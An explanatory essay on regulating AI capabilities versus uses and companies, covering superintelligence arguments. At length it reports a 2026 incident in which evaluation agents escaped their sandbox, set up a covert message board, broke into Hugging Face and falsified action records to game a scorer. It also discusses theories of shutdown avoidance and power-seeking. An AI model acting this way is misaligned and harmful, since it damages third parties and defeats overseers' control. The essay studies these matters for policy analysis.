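# Controlling AI capabilities directly rather than only their products

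## What does it mean to control a capability rather than a product?

Capability-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) sets legal rules for an AI system based on what it can do, regardless of what anyone uses it for. Most existing law is use-based, with rules that depend on the system's purpose or the product it is part of. For example, a hiring tool must not discriminate, and nobody may publish a fake intimate picture of a real person. There is a lot of such law. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in the United States alone, state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. A third approach, entity-based regulation, applies rules to the companies that develop the most advanced AI rather than to a model or a use.

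For older kinds of AI, the difference between a capability and a product hardly mattered. A bank that wanted to score loan applications collected past applications with known results and fitted a model to reproduce them. The model did only that, so a rule on credit scoring covered everything it could do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that general-purpose models are made differently. The developer hides words in a vast amount of text and trains the model to fill the gaps. In learning this, the model forms an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks it wasn't trained on. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and correct computer code. It has these abilities before anyone builds a product with it, and the products inherit them.

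### Terms

A capability is something an AI system can do when someone prompts, equips and runs it well enough, whether or not anyone ever uses it that way. A clumsy prompt or a missing tool can hide a capability, so testers use elicitation, the work of getting a system to show the most it can do. Capability differs from propensity, which is what a system tends to do when left to act. For example, a model might be able to break into a bank's network but never try, or it might try constantly and fail.

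Intelligence here means general capability, the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations. Artificial superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive work, though laws and authors set the threshold differently.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, used as a proxy for what a model can do. Nobody can tell from the amount of compute whether a model has a particular ability, but the developer knows the amount, at least roughly, before training starts. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot recall them.

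### From chips to harm

Harm from AI comes at the end of a chain of events. A developer uses chips, data and algorithms to train a model with certain capabilities, then gives some people access to it, and some of their uses harm people. Curl and Rozenshtein divide this chain by actor into seven stages, from chip makers and cloud companies to end users, and say that a legislature can intervene at each.

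The ability to find flaws in software is one example of a capability. Nearly every program contains errors, and some let an outsider take control of the machine that runs it. A model that can find these errors is as useful to an intruder who wants to exploit them as to a programmer who wants to fix them. What rule could a government write if it feared the intruder?

A government could start with the inputs and forbid the sale of the most advanced chips to certain buyers, as American export controls have done. Chips are a convenient target because so few firms make them. By Curl and Rozenshtein's figures, Nvidia holds 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies all the machines that print the finest circuits. Restricting chips would hinder a foreign group that no court could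 reach, but it would hinder medical research and climate modelling just as much, since they use the same chips. It would also miss anyone who managed to build a model good at finding software flaws with fewer or older chips. Controlling data would be less effective. A government could keep collections of known attack code out of training sets, but a model that has learned to read and repair ordinary code has probably learned much of what an attacker needs. People copy and share algorithms too easily for anything like a border control to work.

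At the training stage, the rule might be a licence. Some researchers have proposed that developers get government approval for any training run above a compute threshold, and that cloud companies refuse to start such a run without it. These companies already meter their customers' computing to bill them, and they can cut off an offender immediately. But the licensing officer has to decide before the model exists, knowing little more than its size. The rule also wouldn't cover runs below the threshold or runs in countries that haven't adopted it.

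A rule on the capability itself would require the developer to test each new model on finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software, and to withhold any model that scored above a set limit. This would be the first rule in the chain to address the ability the government fears, and it would apply before anyone was harmed. It would cover every product built on the model. It would miss abilities that the test failed to elicit, and models that a developer had tuned to score below the limit without making them any safer. It would also keep the model from people who repair software, who need it as much as intruders do.

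Limiting access can avoid that last drawback. The developer keeps the model but must verify customers' identities, admit security teams, turn others away and keep the weights private. This shuts out anonymous intruders while letting defenders continue to use the model. It doesn't help if a copy is stolen, if an open-weight model is already in circulation, or if problems start before anyone outside the developer has access. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) taking unauthorized action against real systems and people during capability tests. The Institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation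 runs.

A law at the point of use forbids anyone to use the tool on a computer without its owner's permission. Most countries already have a rule like this in their criminal law. Of the rules discussed so far, only this one separates someone repairing a computer from someone breaking into it, because the two differ in permission and purpose, and no test of the model can reveal either. But enforcement depends on catching someone, so the rule works badly against people who are abroad or whom the police cannot identify, and worse against a system that acts on nobody's instructions.

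The last option is to apply the rule to the harm itself. A court can make whoever built, sold or ran the system pay for the damage, and a legislature can rule out certain defenses in advance. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, stops defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Legislators don't have to predict how a harm will come about for liability to cover it. But liability requires a defendant who can afford to pay and a loss that money can make good, and an attack that shuts down a region's hospitals may not meet either condition.

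Curl and Rozenshtein draw the rough rule from such comparisons that the further upstream a government acts, the less precise its controls are. A chip maker knows nothing about what a customer will do with a finished model, while a company running an application knows a good deal about how people use it. But more precise control downstream requires somebody to watch what people do. Curl and Rozenshtein advise strengthening defenders where possible rather than restricting the ability to attack, which in the example would mean giving the flaw-finder to the people who maintain software. The two accept that this will not always work, and note that restriction is the only option against nuclear weapons because there is no defensive approach.

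### Threshold, access limit, ceiling

"Controlling capability" can mean three quite different policies, and an argument against one of them may leave the others standing.

The mildest form of capability control is a threshold that triggers duties. Developers may make their models as capable as they like, but they take on extra obligations once a model crosses the threshold. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, works this way. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, and it requires large developers of such models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million if they don't.

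A limit on access allows the capability to exist but determines who may have it. The limit can apply to the finished model, as with identity checks on customers, or to the means of making one, as with export controls on chips.

A capability ceiling prohibits anyone from building a system above a certain level of ability, regardless of its safeguards or purpose. The bills to ban superintelligence take this form. A ban on building can also target something much narrower than general intelligence. For example, a bill in Tennessee proposed making it a felony to train a language model to provide emotional support.

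Under a threshold, the developer of a model that excels at finding flaws must file reports but can carry on. Under an access limit, it can sell only to approved customers, and under a ceiling, it must stop. The effects of a regulator's mistake also differ. If the regulator overrates a model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork under a threshold but loses the model under a ceiling. If the regulator underrates the model, a ceiling fails to block the capability that the law was meant to prevent.

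### The precedent of genetically modified crops

Governments faced a similar choice over crops. By the 1980s biologists could move a gene from one organism into another, and regulators had to decide whether the method itself required new law. The United States decided in 1986, in its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, that it did not. Existing agencies would judge the resulting plant, food or pesticide under existing statutes, mainly by its characteristics. The European Community took the opposite view in a 1990 directive, which the European Union replaced in 2001. Under the European rules, a genetically modified plant must go through a special process of risk assessment and authorisation, whatever its traits.

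Canola that survives weedkiller shows how the product and process approaches differ. Plant breeders can produce it by inserting a gene, or by exposing plant cells to a chemical that causes random mutations and keeping the cells that survive the weedkiller. The European directive requires authorisation for the first plant and exempts the second, at least where the breeder used a long-established mutation method. Canada, which took the product approach further than the United States did, assesses both because its test is whether the trait is new. Supporters of the product approach argued that the danger of a plant lies in its traits and that the method is a poor guide to them. Supporters of the process approach replied that a new method may have effects nobody has yet learned to look for. In practice, the United States did not regulate purely by product. For many years, the Department of Agriculture's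 authority over a modified plant usually depended on whether the developer had used genetic material from a plant pest, which is a fact about process.

In AI, use-based regulation resembles the American approach, and a compute threshold resembles the European one, since it depends on how the developer made the model. A rule on capability doesn't fit neatly into either category. Like the Canadian test, it concerns the finished result, but a seed company knows which trait it has bred for and advertises it, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may have to investigate what the model can do.

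### How existing rules divide

Schwab and colleagues examined whether governments outside the two leading AI powers prohibit AI uses, capabilities or outcomes. They studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but influence how others' models reach people. These were the European Union and nineteen countries, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. In June and July 2026, the researchers searched the primary legal texts and found 101 instruments that dealt with general-purpose AI, including statutes, guidance, strategies and unpassed bills. They coded each instrument provision by provision, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. They classified a prohibition as a use prohibition if it barred a particular application regardless of what the system could do, a capability prohibition if it concerned what a system could do regardless of use,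 and an outcome prohibition if it barred a specified harmful result regardless of design or intent.

Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. The capability prohibitions are also weaker, with only a fifth (about five rules) in binding law, compared with about half of the use prohibitions. Ten of the 24 are from the United Arab Emirates, six from Australia and three from India, where prohibitions tend to be worded as "should" rather than "shall not". None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. Some of the wording also mixes capability with propensity. For example, Emirati ethics texts rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans, which concerns how a system behaves when left to itself. Only the European Union and South Korea have duties, as opposed to bans, that depend on a property of the model, and both use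 training compute as a test (10^25 operations in the EU).

The researchers made one record per section of an instrument, so the counts measure how much a government has written on a subject, not how strict its rules are. They left out defence and national security, where rules on dangerous capabilities might well appear, and they did not choose their twenty jurisdictions at random. Still, prohibitions on uses outnumber prohibitions on capabilities by nearly four to one. The emphasis on uses and outputs remained when the researchers rechecked their main findings without the twelve instruments that were in the sample only because they defined a sub-class such as generative AI.

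Schwab and colleagues see a practical loss in this, because a regulator can test for a capability before release but can enforce a rule on use or outcome only after someone has misbehaved or suffered harm. That advantage depends on the test. Wang and colleagues observe that capability benchmarks often use tasks unlike the work people give to general-purpose models, and they call the link between measured capability and performance on real tasks "quite tenuous". None of the prohibitions in the study's twenty jurisdictions covers an offensive cyber capability, so the point is still hypothetical for the flaw-finding model.

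## Why not regulate only uses and products?

Governments have written far more rules about the uses of AI than about its capabilities, and there is a good argument that they should continue to do so. A model stored on a server hurts nobody until someone does something harmful with it, and that act is usually already illegal, whatever tool the person used. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, a statement by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, compares AI to a hammer. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and lawmakers don't write separate rules for making hammers. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, made a similar comparison in 2024 to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. An inspector can judge whether the blender is safe but has very little to judge in the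 motor alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists who later wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology", make a more careful version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. They ask how a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Such an email might tell the recipient that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees it, so the developer would have to make the model refuse to write ordinary emails too. Disinformation poses the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

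Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong at the target of the attack. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, so they think developers should train models to refuse such requests. They would also keep testing models for dangerous abilities, but to give defenders early warning, since they think people can misuse any model.

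Use-based rules also have institutions ready to enforce them. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine and protects patients' records whether a clerk or an AI tool handles them. When the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, banned fake product reviews, it placed no restrictions on the developers of language models. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* defends that choice by arguing that a model can't distinguish a customer who wants help with an honest review from a spammer. An investigator can tell them apart by looking at the account, the payments and the product.

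Supporters of use-based rules add that the alternatives are too demanding for developers and regulators. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), argues that the maker of a general tool, such as a web browser or word processor, cannot guarantee that no one will use it to do harm. If the law made developers liable for misuse, only large companies with large legal departments could afford to make such tools. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), a regulator who wanted to certify a model in advance would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools not yet invented.

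### Where use-based rules run out

Legislators also struggle to foresee the uses they would need to regulate. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told the Canadian parliament that a general-purpose model has too many uses for a law to list. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect the problem to grow because advanced AI may enable new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity.

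How serious this is depends on the rule. A law against fraud needs no list because it covers fraud by any method, but a law that puts special duties on "high-risk" uses of AI needs either a list or a definition broad enough to replace one. Ball and Ramakrishnan give Texas's HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025, as an example of the second kind of law. The bill would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services or opportunities such as banking, health care or employment. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* emphasizes that regulating only by use or risk often gives the law a far broader scope, and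 the bill is good evidence for that claim.

Some risks also fall outside every agency's remit. NVIDIA, IBM and other companies have suggested that airline regulators could supervise AI in aircraft and medical regulators could supervise AI in hospitals. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation* argues that this leaves nobody in charge of misuse that spans many fields, or of systems that evade human control.

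Another objection is that under product law, courts consider one harm at a time, even though a model's helpful and harmful abilities come from the same source. Leicht points out in *AI Is Not A Product* that a model that tutors children well could also coach criminals, since both depend on general knowledge and skill at explaining. A court hearing a claim about a scam won't weigh the harm against the benefit to a million schoolchildren. Leicht expects a patchwork of restrictions, with each interest group pressing for protection against the harm it knows best and nobody defending the benefits. He would rather aim policy at the companies and at who controls computing power, data and models, and he accepts that some preventable scams and crimes will follow.

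Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the same fact but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. If nobody can separate phishing from email inside the model, they think the law should deal with phishing. Leicht's objection counts against extensive product rules, but it does little to support a capability ceiling, because a ceiling would remove a model's ability to tutor along with its ability to coach criminals. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes a middle position in which some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

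Harm with no user is the hardest problem for use-based rules. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to other failures. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a model could learn during training to deceive the people around it, a fault that its eventual users could hardly detect or correct. Leicht adds that product regulation doesn't cover models that developers use only internally. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan could cite only preliminary experiments, whose meaning researchers disputed, but a real case occurred a year later.

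### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives the findings of a small outside team from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. The team spent six days on OpenAI's premises. It took no payment apart from free computing credits, but OpenAI set the period under study and could redact anything that wasn't public.

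The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the models without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. But agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network and that was connected to the internet.

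Trouble with Artifactory had begun in May, during training. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added more, until the store served as a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Artifactory crashed under the load on 4 July. Responders then discovered the break-in, took the system offline and closed the route the agents had used, but the leaders of the response did not grasp the message board's significance. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

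The next day agents rebuilt the board by writing messages in folder names. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that used it up to 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them for the others. On 11 July agents uploaded a doctored dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return its own secrets, and they were soon running commands on the company's machines. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's network.

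OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company unrelated to the test, as a search for answers. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board. Wijk and colleagues put more emphasis on how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. In Wijk and colleagues' view, the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly supports this account. It adds that OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, which means the attack gained the agents nothing.

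No person had ordered the attack, and no customer was involved. The model that carried out most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial model, but here it ran without the safeguards that customers get. So a model can cause harm before it becomes a product, or without ever becoming one. The incident doesn't show how large such harm might be. The agents obtained credentials, code and limited private data, and injured nobody.

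It also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, and found that this could reduce the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, but they suggest that safety depended heavily on the setting, as the two had argued. The two hadn't considered that the most dangerous setting might be the developer's own laboratory.

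### Which laws covered it?

Breaking into a company's servers is a crime, and Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. That makes prosecution difficult, because the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization. An AI agent can't stand trial, and on the published accounts nobody at OpenAI intended the entry. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the law has no settled way to attribute intent to a company based on a model's reasoning.

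Negligence is a better fit, since the test is only whether a company took reasonable care. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and the dates in OpenAI's own report would help a plaintiff. OpenAI could answer that it knew of no earlier case in which a group of agents had mounted an unauthorized attack, and that the agents got in partly by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's systems and using credentials that users had exposed. In California, AB 316 would bar OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the AI had acted autonomously. A court might also hesitate to award damages, since negligence law often limits compensation for purely financial loss. Ordinary law therefore probably did apply to the incident, but only after the event and only if somebody sued.

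Rules about products would not have applied, because the attack didn't involve a product. Some capability-based rules would also have failed. A law requiring developers to test for hacking ability before release would have required the same kind of test during which the attack happened, and a limit on customers' access wouldn't have affected agents inside the company. A capability ceiling would have prevented the attack only if legislators had set it low enough to forbid training the prototype. The rules most relevant to what went wrong concern the developer's own conduct: how well it seals its sandboxes, who reads the alerts, and whether teams tell each other what they have seen.

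### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate that conduct directly, with an entity-based law that covers all of a company's risky activities. Their sample text would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American companies were at the frontier.

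Their main reason is that companies change more slowly than models do. American law often regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. It regulates medicines individually, because a drug normally doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI resembles banking. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that attached duties to each new model would first have to define "new". A company-wide duty to report regularly on dangerous capabilities and propensities avoids the need for that definition. It can also cover risks that no model-based rule would cover, such as sabotage by an employee or the theft of a valuable algorithm.

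They see another drawback in making the law depend on dangerous capabilities. If a company were regulated only once its model showed such a capability, it would have a reason not to look for one. Basing the law on spending would not create that incentive. The proposal still refers to capability, though, because its sample text defines the relevant research partly by its aim of producing models whose reasoning is comparable to "typical human cognition" or better. A court would have to interpret that phrase, even if a company's aims are easier to prove than a model's abilities.

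In the Hugging Face case, a reporting duty of this kind could have covered what an OpenAI team saw in late May, long before anyone discussed a release. A report might not have prevented the attack, because telling a regulator about a hole in Artifactory doesn't close it. A stricter law might have required the evaluations to stay shut down after 5 July until an independent auditor approved restarting them. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't settle how strict the law should be, and their examples range from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations face.

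State law in the United States has moved part of the way towards this approach. California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model above its compute threshold, and it reserves the heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this mixture, with a trigger based on the model and duties based on the company, as a sensible intermediate step. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from January 2027, took a similar form after amendments replaced a test based on a developer's spending on computing with one based on revenue. It allows 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

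Both laws can apply to a model that has no customers. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. But most of the incidents it requires them to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The listed incident closest to the events of July is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of agents' actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, but the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and in the cases the team saw, the agents' reasoning did not mention deceiving people. A lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents,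 and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds similar uncertainty about the scope of that duty.

A company could try to escape an entity-based law by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan aren't very worried about this, because courts and bank regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that an evasion would be easy to spot. They are more concerned that dangerous capabilities may spread to models that cost far less than $1 billion to develop, which a law aimed at the biggest spenders would miss. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem. They mention restrictions on possessing and using powerful models,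 but think these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They put more hope in strengthening hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure against attack.

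## Is intelligence itself the main danger?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather strengthen hospitals and power grids than restrict powerful models, but stronger defences may not help against a system that can outthink the defenders. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that only a worldwide ban on superintelligence would remove that threat. He runs ControlAI, the campaign group behind a bill to ban superintelligence that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Miotti wants other AI development to continue, so he needs a reason to think that very high intelligence is dangerous in a way that ordinary AI is not.

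The usual argument for that view took shape over about sixty years, and different people supplied different parts of it. In outline, it has five premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals, whatever the goals are.
2. Intelligence gave humans power over other species, and a more intelligent machine could gain power over humans.
3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
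4. Most final goals give an agent reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. Nobody yet knows how to set an AI system's goals reliably.

Supporters of a ban conclude that a system much more intelligent than people would probably take control from them, and that nobody should build one.

### Intelligence and power

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which need not include wisdom or moral sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man so indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays that he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Bostrom allows that this may be irrational, but the man could still plan with great skill, and so be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

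The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the claim about power with the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on what humans do with their forests. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their own future alongside more intelligent machines. In a 2006 draft of the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people underrate the danger because "intelligence" makes them think of the gap between Einstein and an average person rather than the gap between people and mice. He adds that a man with a gun may overpower a professor, but humans needed intelligence to invent guns, and that charm and political cunning also come from the brain.

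In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good expected this process to continue by itself and called it an intelligence explosion. Yet he opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good (1962) had also hoped for a single machine of this kind, run by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict.

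Good and Miotti agree on how powerful the machine would be but recommend opposite policies. They disagree about whether anyone could make it docile, which is a question about its goals.

### Where the goals come from

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A very intelligent machine therefore need not conclude that it should treat people well, and might care only about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom finds support in David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and have no motivation to act on it. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because even if moral beliefs can motivate action on their own, a strong enough desire to calculate the digits of pi could outweigh that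 motivation.

This thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine any particular goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his book *Superintelligence*, likewise stresses that Bostrom supposes only that someone could program a machine with stable and overwhelming final goals. The thesis would be true even if every superintelligent machine ever built turned out to be kind, so it removes one reason for feeling safe without giving a reason for alarm.

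*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Without special precautions, the robot would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, whatever the risk to other people. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteract them.

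Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. For a wide range of final goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps its present goals, thinks better, and has better technology and more resources. Even an agent with a modest goal might seek ever more resources. One that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to check the count, provided that checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. But Bostrom notes that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, and that an agent with powerful rivals faces strategic problems he doesn't claim to understand.

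The remaining premise, that goals are hard to set, has the most evidence from real systems. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe two ways training can go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing, or they may reward the right thing and still get a system that has learned a different goal. Thorstad (2026), who doubts the overall argument, reports examples of both in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One agent, rewarded for leaving few unwatered tomatoes in sight, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

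In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat such failures as the normal result of training. Developers reward behaviour, and the goals a system ends up with may be only loosely connected to that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. Humans later invented sweeteners that contain no energy.

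### Does "limit intelligence" follow?

The definition and the claim about power are about intelligence, and together they imply that a superintelligent system could do enormous harm. Whether it would do so depends on its goals, so the argument also needs the premises about convergence and unreliable training. The two parts are connected by the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that intelligence does not bring good goals with it.

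Limiting intelligence is only one possible response, because a very intelligent system could be as docile as I. J. Good hoped if developers learned to set its goals reliably. Supporters of a ban must also argue that nobody will learn this in time, or that controlling such a system is impossible in principle.

Still, intelligence does affect the premises about goals. Bostrom observes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that resources and survival would serve its purposes. An old chess computer also had one fixed aim, but nobody worried about it because it could not know that it had an off switch. A limit on intelligence would keep every system similarly unaware, even if training stayed as unreliable as it is now.

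### Do most goals lead to a bid for power?

Thorstad thinks the argument goes wrong when it moves from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent would do. Even if power would help with many goals, many intelligent agents might not pursue it. The argument requires the even stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

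Thorstad makes a similar point about bad training. Probably every system will have slightly wrong goals, but a machine that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is no threat to humanity. To be dangerous, a system would have to care so little about people that it would accept their disempowerment in pursuit of its goals. Thorstad doesn't think the tomato and key examples show anything close to this, since they involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

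That test shows that the model understood the objection, but an agent can carry on despite understanding it. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents noted in their reasoning that their actions were arguably unauthorized, and continued anyway. Correcting such behaviour may also be harder than it looks. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), power-seeking often leads to results that trainers reward, so penalizing the power-seeking they notice could teach a model to seek power more discreetly.

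Other researchers have tried to settle the matter with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2021, and Thorstad examines it in detail. An agent moves between states, and each state pays a reward R. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. V(s) is the highest total reward, discounted in this way, that the agent can collect if it starts in state s. An outsider who doesn't know what the agent wants can take the average, E, over possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues then define the power of a state as:

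Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction stops the figure growing without limit as γ approaches 1. So a state has a lot of power if an agent there could expect to do well, whatever its goal turned out to be.

Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers every option another does, and perhaps more, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards make the first state more powerful than the second as make it less powerful. A similar theorem covers what the agent should do. For example, a very patient agent might have to choose between shutting down permanently and going through a door to nine rooms, where it can stay forever in whichever it likes best. If someone assigns ten different rewards at random, one to shutdown and one to each room, the highest is in a room nine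 times out of ten, and in those cases the agent does better to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects that a result about avoiding shutdown doesn't yet show that an agent would harm people. Thorstad also objects that shuffling rewards doesn't show how a real agent will behave, because a real agent has only one set of values. If it values shutdown most, it will shut down, no matter how many of the shuffled rewards would have led it to avoid shutdown.

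Thorstad's best objection is an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The machine does nothing there but count sheep, and it can never leave. With a hundred such states and nine rooms, the highest reward is in Dreamland about 92 per cent of the time. So either designers could make most agents enter Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to fix, or a sensible agent would see that counting sheep in a hundred slightly different ways is much the same as shutting down. Thorstad sympathizes with the second answer, but it means that the number of states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

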